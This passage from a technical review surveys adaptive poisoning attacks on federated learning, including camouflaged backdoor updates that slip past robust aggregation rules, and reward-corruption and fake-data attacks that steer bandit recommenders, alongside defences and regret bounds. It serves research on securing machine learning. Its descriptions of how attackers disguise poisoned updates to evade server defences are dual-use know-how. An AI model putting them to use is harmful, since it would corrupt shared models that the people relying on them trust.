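Attackers can also disguise their updates without using feedback. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), the attacker adds two terms to its training loss, one for accuracy on clean data and one for how normal its update looks. The attacker takes ten steps on these terms for every step on the malicious goal. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes later attacks that keep each parameter, or the update's distance from other updates, within the normal range.

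### Checking whether the last update got through

*Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) proposes an attack called Chameleon Poisoning that adjusts the amount of camouflage in every round. The goal is a backdoor that makes the shared model assign a chosen label to pictures of one class when they contain a small white square.

The attacker first has to find out whether its last update had any effect. The difference between two successive shared models also reflects the other clients' updates, so comparing them is not enough. Instead, the attacker trains several small models on its own data, some with the backdoor and some without. It then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their outputs on pictures with the white square. The attacker applies this classifier to the shared model and computes v_t, the share of these pictures on which the classifier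 labels the model as backdoored.

The attacker then trains its next update with the loss

$$L_t=L_{\text{pois}}+\alpha_t L_{\text{prox}},\qquad \alpha_t=1-\bar v_t,$$

where L_pois falls as the local model learns the backdoor, L_prox measures how far that model is from the last shared one, and v̄_t is the average of v over the last few rounds. If v was 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 in the last three rounds, α is 0.8 and the attacker puts a lot of weight on looking normal. After three rounds at 0.9, α is only 0.1.

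McGaughey and colleagues also tried replacing v with the backdoor's success rate on the shared model. This version got past the rules too, but it was still too cautious, because the success rate stayed low for some time after the attacker's updates started getting through. The classifier detected the change earlier. However, v measures whether the backdoor is in the model, not whether the server accepted the latest update. If an old backdoor persists, the attacker may reduce its camouflage just as the server begins to reject its updates.

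In the tests, one of ten clients was malicious, all ten took part in every round, and their data were similar. The next table compares attack success rates with those of an ordinary backdoor attack without camouflage.

| Rule | Fashion-MNIST, plain attack | Fashion-MNIST, Chameleon | CIFAR-10, plain attack | CIFAR-10, Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 99.2% | 1.4% | 83.0% |
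| Bulyan | 0% | 96.1% | 0.8% | 82.1% |
| AlignIns | 0.2% | 98.4% | 2.5% | 33.6% |
| Robust learning rate | 29.9% | 99.8% | 26.2% | 97.4% |
| Median | 24.3% | 20.4% | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 28.4% | 26.2% | 23.1% | 37.4% |
| RFA (geometric median) | 99.8% | 98.0% | 43.4% | 45.7% |
| FoolsGold | 98.8% | 98.6% | 47.0% | 47.5% |

McGaughey and colleagues report an average increase of 47.07%. This must mean percentage points, since the 18 differences in the table average 46.9 points. The gain averages 82 points against the first five rules but only 2.5 against the other four. RFA and FoolsGold had hardly stopped the plain attack, so there was little room for improvement against them. The median and the trimmed mean process each parameter separately, which McGaughey and colleagues say makes the effect of the attacker's update harder to detect.

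The headline figure also comes from using whichever of three distance measures for L_prox worked best against each rule. An attacker who does not know the rule could not do this in practice and would have to pick one measure. On CIFAR-10, the average gain is 43 points with the best measure for each rule, 38 with the Euclidean distance or the Huber loss throughout, and only 3.5 with cosine similarity throughout.

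Some robust rules helped the attacker once its updates looked normal. The plain attack reached 50.6% on CIFAR-10 when the server averaged all updates, well below Chameleon's 83% against Multi-Krum. In these tests Multi-Krum averaged only three of the ten updates, so a malicious update that got through made up a third of the average rather than a tenth. With Krum, a malicious update that got through became the entire new model.

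The plain attack has no camouflage, so these comparisons do not isolate the contribution of feedback. Isolating it would require a comparison with an attacker who keeps α constant. The attack arrived at high values of α for the median and mostly low ones for Krum, so a single constant would probably not suit every rule. But an attacker who guessed a moderate value might get much of the gain without feedback.

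### Training an attack policy on a simulated server

Chameleon follows a formula set in advance. *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the attacker find its own rule by reinforcement learning. In each round, the attacker observes the last two hidden layers of the shared model and how many of the attacker's clients the server has selected. It then sets the share of poisoned data, the length and speed of local training, and how far to pull the most unusual parameters back towards those of an honest update. Its reward depends on how the shared model performs on clean and triggered inputs after any defence the server applies.

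The attacker learns this policy before the real training begins, on a simulated server that uses the attacker's own data in place of the other clients' data. Learning on the real system would take too long. In the experiments, 5 of 100 clients were malicious and the server selected 10 per round, so in 58% of rounds none of the attacker's clients took part.

With Krum or the median, the learned attack's backdoor reached a success rate of nearly 100% within 100 rounds. An ordinary backdoor attack fluctuated and never got that high. When the server used norm bounding, which limits the size of each update, the learned attack needed 220 rounds, while the ordinary one never exceeded 50%. Li, Wu and colleagues also tested how long the backdoor lasts if the attacker stops after 100 rounds and the server uses plain averaging. At round 300, the learned attack still succeeded 80% of the time, and the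 three other attacks succeeded less than 40% of the time.

These results depend on the attacker knowing the defence. When the attacker trained its policy against plain averaging but the real server used norm bounding, the attack failed because the policy had learned to send updates that were too large. The rival attacks had no simulator for tuning their settings, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of knowing the defence from the benefit of reacting to the current model. Comparing the policy with a fixed setting tuned on the same simulator would show how much reacting adds.

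### Adapting the trigger

Zhang, Jia and colleagues, in *A3FL*, published at NeurIPS 2023, let the attacker change the backdoor's trigger. A trigger that works on the malicious client's own model may stop working once the server has mixed in the other updates, and later training can erase it. The attacker cannot predict those updates, so it prepares for a deliberately pessimistic case, a shared model that has learned to ignore the trigger. When the server selects one of its clients, the attacker looks for the trigger δ that solves

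$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[L(x\oplus\delta,\tilde y;\theta_t)+\lambda L(x\oplus\delta,\tilde y;\theta'_t)\right].$$

Here x ⊕ δ is an input with the trigger added, ỹ is the label the attacker wants, θ_t is the current shared model, and θ′_t is a copy the attacker has trained to label triggered inputs correctly. The attacker observes only the shared model. It then trains its local model with the new trigger and sends the update.

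The experiments compared A3FL with four other backdoor attacks across 13 aggregation rules and defences. The server selected 10 of 100 clients per round, and the attacker was active for 100 rounds near the end of training. With norm clipping and a single malicious client, A3FL succeeded on 99.75% of triggered inputs, compared with 13.9% for the best of the other attacks. The server would have selected that client only about ten times. With five malicious clients, A3FL's success rate was still above 80% a thousand rounds after the attack ended, while the other attacks quickly fell below 50%.

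The look-ahead term seems to contribute little to the success rate. Under norm clipping, varying its weight from zero up changed the success rate by at most half a point, though the term may matter more for how long the backdoor lasts. A3FL also doesn't limit how far the malicious client's model may move from the shared one, whereas two of the attacks it was compared with do, which could explain part of its lead. A trigger optimised against the current model might also fool that model without any poisoning, as an ordinary adversarial example does.

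### Staying inside the server's boundary

*Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, by Zhao, Shi and colleagues (AAAI 2026), presents BAPerturb, an attack that aims to lower the model's overall accuracy. Unlike Chameleon, which tests whether its updates get through, BAPerturb estimates in advance what the server will accept. It treats every defence as a boundary around the updates the server trusts. The boundary is hard if the server discards updates outside it, and soft or semi-soft if the server only gives them less weight.

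The attacker uses the last update sent by the server as an estimate of the centre of the trusted region. It compares the updates of the clients it controls with this centre, picks a starting point inside the estimated boundary, and flips the signs of some parameters. The small shifts should add up over many rounds. (The published algorithm is hard to follow exactly, since one step adds a single number to a vector.)

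Zhao, Shi and colleagues tested BAPerturb and six earlier attacks against 13 aggregation rules on three datasets, with 1,000 or 3,400 clients. Their "attack success rate" is the model's error rate, so an attack with no effect still scores above zero. BAPerturb caused the highest error in 22 of the 39 combinations of rule and dataset, tied for the highest in 5, and did worse than at least one earlier attack in the other 12. Against the geometric median on MNIST, it raised the error to 88%, compared with at most 4% for the other attacks. Two newer rules, FLAME and RoseAgg, kept the error under BAPerturb below 20% on all three datasets.

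The paper specifies only that the attacker controls less than half of the clients. This makes the results hard to compare with those of the other attacks, because an attacker with 40% of the clients could shift the centre of the trusted region far more easily than one with 5%.

### Defences that train against simulated attackers

The server can use reinforcement learning too. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, model the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. The server moves first, without knowing which type of attacker it faces. It looks for a starting policy θ that solves

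$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[J_D\bigl(\theta+\eta\hat\nabla_{\theta}J_D(\tau),\,\phi^*_{\xi},\,\xi\bigr)\right],$$

where ξ is the attack type, φ*_ξ is that attacker's best response, J_D is the server's total reward, and τ is a record of the training so far. The term with η is a correction the server makes after seeing some of the real attack. The best starting policy is therefore the one that works best after this correction, which may not be the one that works best unchanged.

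The policy sets three numbers that control how the server combines updates and how it cleans the finished model. Before training begins, the server adjusts this policy against a range of attacks, using simulated clients with images generated from 100 or 200 real ones. It continues to adjust the policy during the first 50 or 100 rounds of real training.

The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 for a simpler version, meta-RL, which was trained only against attacks that do not react to the server. Each cell gives the model's accuracy, then the backdoor's success rate. FLTrust compares clients' updates with one that the server computes from its own clean data, and neuron clipping limits neuron activations in the trained model.

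| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust and neuron clipping | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% / 10.0% | 71.0% / 10.6% | 70.5% / 10.0% |
| Ordinary backdoor | 71.4% / 100% | 71.0% / 10.6% | 71.1% / 1.4% |
| Backdoor with a divided trigger | 70.1% / 78.2% | 66.2% / 99.5% | 67.0% / 28.4% |
| Divided trigger plus an attack on accuracy | 11.2% / 18.2% | 60.3% / 84.2% | 69.3% / 21.4% |

(The first two results for FLTrust are identical to four decimal places, so one may be a copying error.)

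Meta-RL did well here, but it had trained against every type of attack in the table. Against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which it had not seen in training, it adapted slowly on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10. The full version trains against such attackers and defended much better against them, and also against a conventional attack on accuracy that it had not seen in training.

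Backdoors with an unknown trigger remained difficult to defend against. When the server prepared its defence using its own triggers, the real trigger still worked nearly 50% of the time at the end of training. The defence worked better when the server reconstructed the trigger and some of the clients' data from their updates, but reconstructing that data undermines the privacy that federated learning is supposed to offer.

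Li, Li and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the defence can do against an unseen attack than against the simulated ones. The bound depends on the statistical distance between the training histories that these attacks produce. Even if two attacks differ only slightly in each round, their histories can become almost completely distinguishable over hundreds of rounds, and the bound then guarantees nothing. In practice, the defence's value depends on whether its designers simulated an attack close enough to the real one.

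### Switching between aggregation rules

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to choose the aggregation rule anew in each round. *FedStrategist* (Haque, Kamal and Hossain, 2025) treats plain averaging, the median and Krum as the three arms of a bandit. The server computes three statistics: the variance of the updates' sizes, how well their directions agree, and the size of the average update. From these it predicts each rule's reward, defined as the gain in accuracy minus λ times the computation the rule requires. It then picks the rule with the highest sum of predicted reward and a bonus for uncertainty.

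In the tests on CIFAR-10, 5 of 20 clients were malicious.

| Clients' data and attack | Plain averaging | Median | Krum | FedStrategist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different data, oversized updates | 20.2% | 27.4% | 10.0% | 28.7% |
| Moderately different data, updates of normal size | 39.4% | 33.3% | 21.4% | 38.8% |
| Similar data, oversized updates | 43.3% | 44.4% | 40.0% | 44.3% |

The figures are final accuracies. Switching beat the best fixed rule by 1.35 points in the first case but not in the other two. It can still be useful if the operator does not know which rule will work best, because FedStrategist was never far behind. Haque and colleagues describe Krum as the best fixed rule in the third case, but by their own figures it was the worst.

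They also present raising λ as a way to make the server more cautious. However, their reward penalizes the robust rules more than plain averaging, so raising λ makes the robust rules less attractive. In the second case, the server chose plain averaging in 92–94% of rounds at every setting. Neither simulated attacker reacts to the server's choice of rule. An attacker that did could wait for conditions in which the server tends to use plain averaging and only then send a damaging update.

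### Attacker knowledge and client share

How much these attacks matter outside the laboratory depends on how real servers combine updates. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 federated-learning platforms and simulators, only three of which offer a robust aggregation rule such as Krum. An attacker has much less need to disguise malicious updates if the server simply averages them. McGaughey and colleagues' ordinary backdoor attack succeeded 99.2% of the time against plain averaging on Fashion-MNIST.

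The four attacks make quite different demands:

| Attack | Malicious clients in the tests | Clients taking part per round | Knowledge beyond the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 1 of 10 | All | None, except for picking the best distance measure |
| Reinforcement-learned | 5 of 100 | 10 | The defence, training method, number of clients and selection rate |
| A3FL | 1 to 20 of 100 | 10 | None |
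| BAPerturb | Under half of 1,000 or 3,400 | 10% | Apparently the type of defence |

None of these attacks needs to see the honest clients' updates, which Chen and colleagues consider an impractical requirement of some earlier attacks. Waiting for those updates would also delay the attacker's response, and servers often drop clients that respond late. Heavy computation could also make the attacker late. A3FL optimises its trigger for 40 epochs in a round where an honest client trains for two, and Chameleon trains several extra models, so the attacker may need a faster machine than an ordinary participant has.

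Random selection is a bigger obstacle. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, an attacker needs to control about 70 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four picked in a given round. A particular client has a one in 100,000 chance of being picked five rounds in a row. Chen and colleagues re-ran well-known attacks under such conditions, with clients that differed in their data and equipment. Results became less stable and depended more on the dataset, and several attacks that had looked consistently strong either stopped working or visibly reduced the model's accuracy.

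Client selection matters most for Chameleon, because the attack needs regular feedback. If the server picked the malicious client only every tenth round on average, the client would typically wait through nine rounds of honest training after each update before seeing the model again. The attack is better suited to a small consortium, such as ten hospitals that all take part in every round, where one dishonest member already makes up 10% of the clients. But hospitals have different patients, and the clients in the tests had similar data. Greater differences between honest updates would make a malicious update harder to detect, but could also make it harder for the attacker to tell whether the server had accepted it.

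## Corrupting the feedback of an online learner

A recommender system that learns from clicks is often a bandit learner, so it gets click feedback only on the items it shows. A few false clicks early on can keep it from ever collecting the data that would correct their effect.

In this setting, the attacker alters the rewards the learner sees or the information the learner uses to choose an action. K is now the number of actions (arms), T is the number of rounds, and C is the budget, the total size of the changes to the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, a budget of 100 lets the attacker erase 100 clicks. Regret here means the learner's regret, measured in true rewards, so the attacker wants it to be high.

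### Before or after the learner chooses

With weak corruption, the attacker decides how to change the reward of every action before the learner draws one. With strong corruption, it decides after seeing which action the learner has drawn, and usually the true reward as well. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) uses these terms, but other papers differ. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the first case "corruption" by a medium adversary and the second an "attack" by a strong one, and reserves "weak" for an oblivious adversary. The attacker is adaptive in both cases, and strong adaptive in the second.

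The budgets also differ in which changes they count. Under weak corruption, the largest change the attacker prepared in a round counts against its budget, even if the learner picks an action whose reward the attacker left alone. Under strong corruption, only changes to rewards the learner observes count.

The difference matters most for learners that choose at random. Such a learner sees an action's reward only when it picks that action, so it compensates for the missing rounds by dividing the reward by p, the probability of picking the action. It records 0 for the action in all other rounds. These estimates are correct on average, but when p = 0.01, each observed reward is multiplied by 100.

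Over 10,000 rounds, the learner picks this action about 100 times. An attacker limited to weak corruption might raise the action's reward by 1 in ten rounds. Each change has a 1% chance of reaching the learner and is multiplied by 100 if it does, so the ten changes raise the sum of the estimates by 10 on average. An attacker capable of strong corruption can make the same ten changes only in rounds where the learner has picked the action, which raises the sum by 1,000. The first attacker would need a budget of 1,000 to match that increase on average.

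This advantage disappears if the learner is predictable. Many standard algorithms always pick the action with the highest score, so anyone who knows the history can work out the next choice. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, point out that an attacker can then corrupt the feedback from the best action exactly when the learner is about to pick it. Choosing randomly protects a learner from weak corruption but helps much less against strong corruption.

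### Why steering a learner is cheap

An attacker who wants a learner to pick a mediocre target action nearly all the time can set the reward to 0 whenever the learner picks anything else, and leave the target's rewards unchanged. The target then looks like the best action, so a good learner soon stops trying the others, and the attacker has almost nothing left to corrupt.

If the target's average reward is 0.5, every other action appears to be 0.5 worse. A learner whose regret on such a problem is at most R therefore picks other actions at most 2R times on average, so the total corruption is at most 2R on average. With R = 500 and T = 100,000 rounds, the learner picks the target at least 99,000 times on average, with total corruption of at most 1,000. If the truly best action has an average reward of 0.9, the learner loses about 39,600 in reward over those 99,000 rounds.

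Wang and colleagues cite a general result: if a learner has regret R without an attack, some attack with a budget proportional to R makes its regret grow in proportion to T, the number of rounds. In a stochastic bandit problem, where each action has a fixed reward distribution, good learners settle on an action quickly and have regret of order log T, so a budget of that order is enough to mislead them. Algorithms for adversarial bandits, where an opponent may set new rewards in every round, explore more and have regret of order √T. Corrupting them takes a larger budget, but still a vanishing share of T.

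If the learner's choices are unpredictable, an attacker that could not see the action would have to change rewards in every round to get the same effect, as Wang and colleagues note.

### Fake users

Far more attackers can create fake accounts than can intercept genuine feedback in every round. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker that leaves genuine feedback unchanged and adds false records, each consisting of an action and a reward. The attacker can add records for any action, not only the one the learner just picked.

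One of their victims is the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which picks the action with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}}.$$

Here μ̂_i is the action's average reward so far, N_i is the number of records for it, and σ measures how much rewards vary. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that rises slowly with time t, so the learner eventually returns to an action it has neglected.

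The attacker waits until the learner has picked a rival action N = (log T)/δ₀² times, where δ₀ is a setting the attacker chooses. It then adds enough false records to push the rival's average at least 3σδ₀ below a cautious estimate of the target's average. The rival's bonus stays at or below 3σδ₀ through round exp(Nδ₀²) = T, so the learner does not pick the rival again.

For clicks, σ is at most 0.5. Suppose T is 100,000, δ₀ is 0.2 and the target's average is 0.5, with no estimation error. The attacker waits until the system has picked a rival 288 times, then needs to push the rival's average down to 0.2. If that average was 0.8, one false reward of −172.6 would be enough. Since the system accepts only 0 or 1, the attacker instead adds 864 false records of users who did not click. A third version of the attack spreads these records over time, with a limit on each batch and a waiting period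 between batches.

In tests with ten films from MovieLens, a large collection of film ratings, the learner picked the target in nearly all rounds after a short initial phase, even when the attacker could add only five records at a time. The attacker follows a simple feedback rule in which the learner's counts and averages determine when it acts and how many records it adds.

The paper gives the total corruption as order √(log T), which would match a known lower bound. But reaching this order requires δ₀ to grow with √(log T), which pushes the rival's average further and further below the target's. If rewards are on a fixed scale, the rival's average soon reaches the bottom of it. With clicks and a target average of 0.5, for example, δ₀ cannot exceed 1/3, so the corruption per rival is of order log T.

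### Promoting the target or suppressing its rivals

The attacks described so far make rivals look bad, but sellers who buy reviews usually buy praise for their own products. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) work out how an attacker should divide its effort between these two tactics. Their attacker adds all its false records to the learner's initial data before deployment, so it gets no feedback during the run.

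Suppose the target's true average is close to the lowest possible reward. Let R now stand for the width of the reward scale, and let ρ be how far the attacker keeps the target's average above the bottom of that scale. The number of false records it needs is roughly

$$\frac{T\rho}{R}+\frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{\rho^2}.$$

The first term is the number of top rewards for the target. It grows with T because up to T genuine rewards will dilute them. The second is the number of bottom rewards for the K−1 rivals. If the target's average is higher, the learner can remain more uncertain about the rivals without picking them, so the attacker needs fewer of these records. The value of ρ that minimizes the total makes the first term exactly twice the second, so the attacker should use two thirds of its records to promote the target.

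With ten actions, a million rounds and clicks as rewards, the best ρ is about 0.08. The attacker needs about 82,000 false clicks for the target and about 4,600 false non-clicks for each of the nine other actions, which together make up about an eighth of all rounds. This total grows as T^{2/3}, apart from a logarithmic factor, so at a billion rounds the share would fall to about 1.4%.

If the target's true average is well above the minimum, the attacker can use almost all of its corruption to suppress rivals, and the total corruption needed drops to order K log T. But the attacker has to know in advance that the average is that high. The attack relies on a cautious estimate from the clean records, and the experiments had only five per film, so few that the estimate is always at the bottom of the scale. By the paper's formula, an attacker would need about 130 clean records before it could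 treat a target with an observed average of 0.5 as better than the worst possible film.

The target in the experiments was a film that only 11 of 669 raters had liked. After the attack without feedback, UCB picked it in every round of every run. Zeng and colleagues compared this with an attacker that stays active throughout and lowers the reward whenever the learner picks another film. At a million rounds, the learner still picked other films nearly half the time. This attacker can't push the other films' rewards below 0, and the target's average was only 0.016, so the target's advantage was small. The attacker without feedback did better because it could also corrupt the target's record.

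In some systems, the attacker can also choose which kind of feedback to corrupt. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) examines learners whose actions use up limited resources. The attacker corrupted the same 1,200 of 40,000 rounds in each test, with the same effective budget. A robust learner's relative regret was 0.42% when the attacker changed rewards, 0.91% when it changed the reported resource use, and 0.66% when it split the budget between the two. False consumption figures distort both the learner's estimates and its record of what it has left. The percentages measure total regret, so they do not show exactly how much the corruption added in each case.

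### An attacker that is itself a bandit learner

*An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, March 2026) presents AdvBandit, an attack on a contextual bandit learner. Such a learner receives a description of each option, such as features of the user and the item, before it chooses. AdvBandit alters these descriptions and leaves the rewards unchanged. The attacker sees the true descriptions and the learner's choices, but not the rewards or the learner's parameters.

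The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker fits a model of the victim to its choices in the last 400 rounds or so, and refits it every 100 rounds.
2. It gives each new set of descriptions three scores. These estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, the reward the victim would lose, and how far the victim's defences would trust the altered input. Only the lowest of the three scores counts, after weighting.
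3. It attacks if this score ranks high enough among all scores so far. The threshold depends on the attacks and rounds left, as in Sun and colleagues' attack on reinforcement learners. With 200 attacks for 5,000 rounds, the attacker starts by accepting only the top 4%.
4. It chooses three weights for the attack objective. They set how much importance to give to misleading the victim, to keeping the input statistically normal, and to avoiding sudden changes from one attack to the next.
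5. It uses projected gradient descent on its model to find the alteration, submits it, and records how well it worked.

Step 4 is the attacker's own bandit problem, in which each arm is a combination of weights from a continuous range. The attacker uses the results of combinations already tried to predict how well similar ones would work, with a statistical model called a Gaussian process.

The attacker must act before the victim chooses, so randomness in the victim's choices should give it some protection. On restaurant ratings from Yelp, the attack succeeded 66% of the time against a victim that uses Thompson sampling, and 77–79% of the time against two that use upper confidence bounds. It succeeded 53–58% of the time against two victims designed to be robust.

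The next table shows how the damage to one of the robust victims grew with the budget. The last column gives the extra regret per attack since the previous row.

| Attacks in 5,000 rounds | Regret, AdvBandit | Regret, best other attack | Extra regret per added attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 112 | 59 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 200 | 126 | 1.76 |
| 150 | 295 | 178 | 1.90 |
| 200 | 393 | 231 | 1.96 |
| 250 | 447 | 333 | 1.08 |
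| 300 | 525 | 368 | 1.56 |
| 350 | 645 | 436 | 2.40 |
| 400 | 703 | 461 | 1.16 |

The average regret per attack falls from 2.24 with 50 attacks to 1.76 with 400. Returns therefore diminish overall, but not steadily, and the step from 300 to 350 attacks has the largest gain of any step. Telikani and Gandomi use 200 attacks as their standard budget, partly because they say the regret per attack peaks there, although it peaks at 50 in their own figures.

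The paper also tests what each part of the attack contributes, again with 200 attacks on the same victim and data. The full attack caused a regret of 673, although the budget table gives 393 for what seems to be the same setting. Attacking at random times reduced the regret to 289. Attacking in all 5,000 rounds increased it only to 721, and defences detected more than twice the share of attacks. If these figures are right, attacking a well-chosen 4% of rounds causes 93% as much regret as attacking every round.

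Fixing all three weights at 1 reduced the regret to 287, which suggests that the attacker's bandit adds a lot to the regret. However, the weights it chose against this victim were nearly equal, at about 0.85, 0.93 and 0.92. It is hard to see why equal fixed weights would do so much worse, unless most of the gain comes from adjusting the weights to each situation. The unexplained gap between 393 and 673 is another reason to treat these comparisons with caution.

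### Defences and their bounds

Lykouris and colleagues introduced the corruption model for stochastic bandits, and Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) improved on their results in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*. Both papers assume weak corruption. Wang and colleagues defend against strong corruption, as do Di and Gu.

In the next table, Δ is the gap between an action's average reward and that of the best action, and Σ1/Δ is the sum of 1/Δ over all actions except the best one. The bounds omit constants and most logarithmic factors. In the last row, d is the number of features that describe an action.

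| Defence | Corruption | Must know C? | Regret at most | Effect of C | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues, wider intervals | Weak | Yes | (1 + C) Σ1/Δ | Adds, scaled by the gaps | C |
| Lykouris and colleagues, layers | Weak | No | KC Σ1/Δ | Multiplies | C |
| Gupta and colleagues | Weak | No | Σ1/Δ + KC | Adds | C |
| Wang and colleagues, wider intervals | Strong | Yes | Σ1/Δ + KC | Adds | Σ1/Δ + KC |
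| Wang and colleagues, phases | Strong | No | √(KT) + KC² | Adds | √T + C² |
| Wang and colleagues, model selection | Strong | No | KC√T or √(KC) T^{2/3} | Multiplies | C√T or √C T^{2/3} |
| Di and Gu | Strong | Yes | √(dT log K) + dC | Adds | dC |

(The lower bounds for phases and model selection apply only to learners whose upper bounds have the same form.)

An example from Lykouris and colleagues shows why the learner's loss must depend on C. One action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the attacker makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses C/2 in reward on average.

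#### Wider confidence intervals

Successive elimination is a standard method for stochastic bandits. The learner tries all remaining actions in turn and keeps a confidence interval around each action's average reward. It permanently drops an action once that action's interval lies entirely below another's. An attacker should therefore corrupt the best action's rewards early, because the learner drops that action after on the order of log T false rewards.

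A learner that knows C can widen each interval to

$$\hat\mu\pm\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(2KT/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{C}{n}\right),$$

where n is the number of times it has tried the action and δ is the failure probability it accepts. The extra term is enough because changes with a total size of C can shift an average of n rewards by at most C/n. If C is 100, the extra width is 0.1 after 1,000 tries.

The timing of the attack then matters much less, because the attacker can no longer get the best action dropped, except with a small probability. It can only make the learner spend longer on poor actions. To rule out an action with gap Δ, the learner needs roughly C/Δ extra tries, each of which loses Δ, so the added loss is about C per action and KC in total. This argument doesn't depend on random choice, so it also holds for strong corruption. Lykouris and colleagues allowed for C/Δ² extra tries, which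 gives their weaker bound.

The weakness is that the learner must assume a value for C. If that value is too low, the attacker can still get the best action dropped, and regret may grow in proportion to T. If it is too high, the learner explores for too long, even when nobody attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest √(T/K) as a simple default. It adds regret of order √(KT), which is about what a learner risks anyway when the actions are hard to tell apart. With ten actions and a million rounds, however, the default protects against a budget of only about 316.

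#### Layers and random choice

Lykouris and colleagues' second defence works when C is unknown. The learner runs about log T copies, or layers, of successive elimination, and uses layer ℓ in a given round with probability 2^{−ℓ}. Higher layers run less often, so they learn more slowly but receive less of the corruption, which makes them harder to mislead. If C is 1,000, layer 10 on average runs in one round out of 1,024 and receives about one unit of corruption. When a layer drops an action, all lower layers drop it too.

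Against this defence, the attacker does best to mislead the fast layers early. The learner then mostly follows their wrong choice until a slower layer overrules them. This takes about C times as long as it would without corruption, which is why C multiplies the regret.

Gupta and colleagues avoid this by never dropping an action permanently. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last. In every epoch it tries each action about λ/Δ̂² times, in random order, where Δ̂ is the gap it estimated in the previous epoch and λ is a large constant. It then computes new estimates from the latest epoch alone, so the effect of an early attack soon fades. To keep the best action looking bad for the whole run, an attacker limited to weak corruption would have to corrupt a constant share of every epoch, which requires a budget proportional to T.

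Strong corruption defeats this protection. An action that appears to be 0.5 worse than the best gets about the same number of tries in every epoch, however long the epoch is. An attacker that sees the learner's choices needs to corrupt only those tries, so the total corruption it uses grows with the number of epochs, which is of order log T. The layered algorithm has a similar problem. If the fast layers have dropped an action, a try of that action usually comes from a slow layer, and the attacker can save its budget for those rounds.

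#### Strong corruption with a known or unknown budget

The lower bound of KC for strong corruption holds because the attacker can make the best of K actions look average whenever the learner tries it. Each try uses at most 1 unit of the attacker's budget C, so the attacker can keep this up for at least C tries. The learner doesn't know which action is best, so it has to try each one about C times. Under weak corruption, the attacker would use budget in every round, whether or not the learner tried the best action.

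A learner that doesn't know the corruption budget C faces a trade-off between low regret on clean data and robustness, because an attacker can force regret of order T with a budget proportional to the learner's regret without an attack. If that regret is of order √T, a budget of order √T is enough. In a bound of the form √T plus a power of C, the exponent of C must therefore be at least 2. For the same reason, a learner that doesn't know C can't have both logarithmic regret on clean data and a bound that adds only a power of C. According to *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), Yang and colleagues showed in 2020 that knowing the budget makes a difference when the attacker acts after the learner.

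Wang and colleagues' first algorithm for this case works in phases. Each phase is twice as long as the one before and allows for half as much corruption. An attacker that knows this should save its budget for the late phases, when the learner allows for less corruption than the remaining budget can cause. But by then the learner has so many observations that the attacker can only make it drop the best action for one that is almost as good.

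The second algorithm runs copies of the elimination method that assume budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and uses another bandit algorithm to learn which copy to use. For budgets between about √T and T^{2/3}, only one of the three bounds stays below T, and it belongs to a version of this second algorithm.

The experiments used ten actions with average rewards from 0.45 to 0.9 and ran for 200,000 rounds. With a budget of 9,000, model selection was the only method for unknown budgets whose regret grew more slowly than T. Lykouris and colleagues' layered algorithm failed at that budget. The bounds for unknown C don't explain this success, because even at the smallest non-zero budget, 3,000, they all exceed 200,000, which is more than the learner could lose. The attacker used a standard strategy from 2018 that was not designed against these defences. An attacker that saved its budget for the late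 phases would be a harder test.

#### Linear rewards that change in every round

Di and Gu consider a learner whose actions are lists of d numbers, where an action's reward is a weighted sum of its numbers. An opponent may choose new weights in every round, and a strong attacker then changes the reward the learner sees. Because the weights can change, the learner cannot estimate an action's reward by averaging its past rewards. Earlier algorithms divided the observed reward by the probability of the chosen action, which gives the attacker the hundredfold leverage described above when that probability is 0.01.

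Their algorithm replaces the inverse probability with a number for each action, called a radius, that controls how far a false reward can shift the estimates. This makes the estimates slightly wrong even without an attack, so the algorithm corrects for the error using the same radii. For general sets of actions, the regret is of order d√T + dC, while the best earlier bound had √(d³T) in place of d√T. With d = 20 and a million rounds, the first term falls from about 89,000 to 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

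The part that depends on the attacker is still dC, and the lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this order. Under weak corruption, C is multiplied by only √d instead of d, or about 4.5 instead of 20 in this example, although the weak budget also counts changes the learner never sees. The learner must know C in advance. For a continuous range of actions, the algorithm also needs a grid whose size grows exponentially with d. Ten values for each of 20 features would give 10^20 actions, so Di and Gu leave open whether a practical algorithm can reach the same bound.

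## How much adaptivity adds in theory

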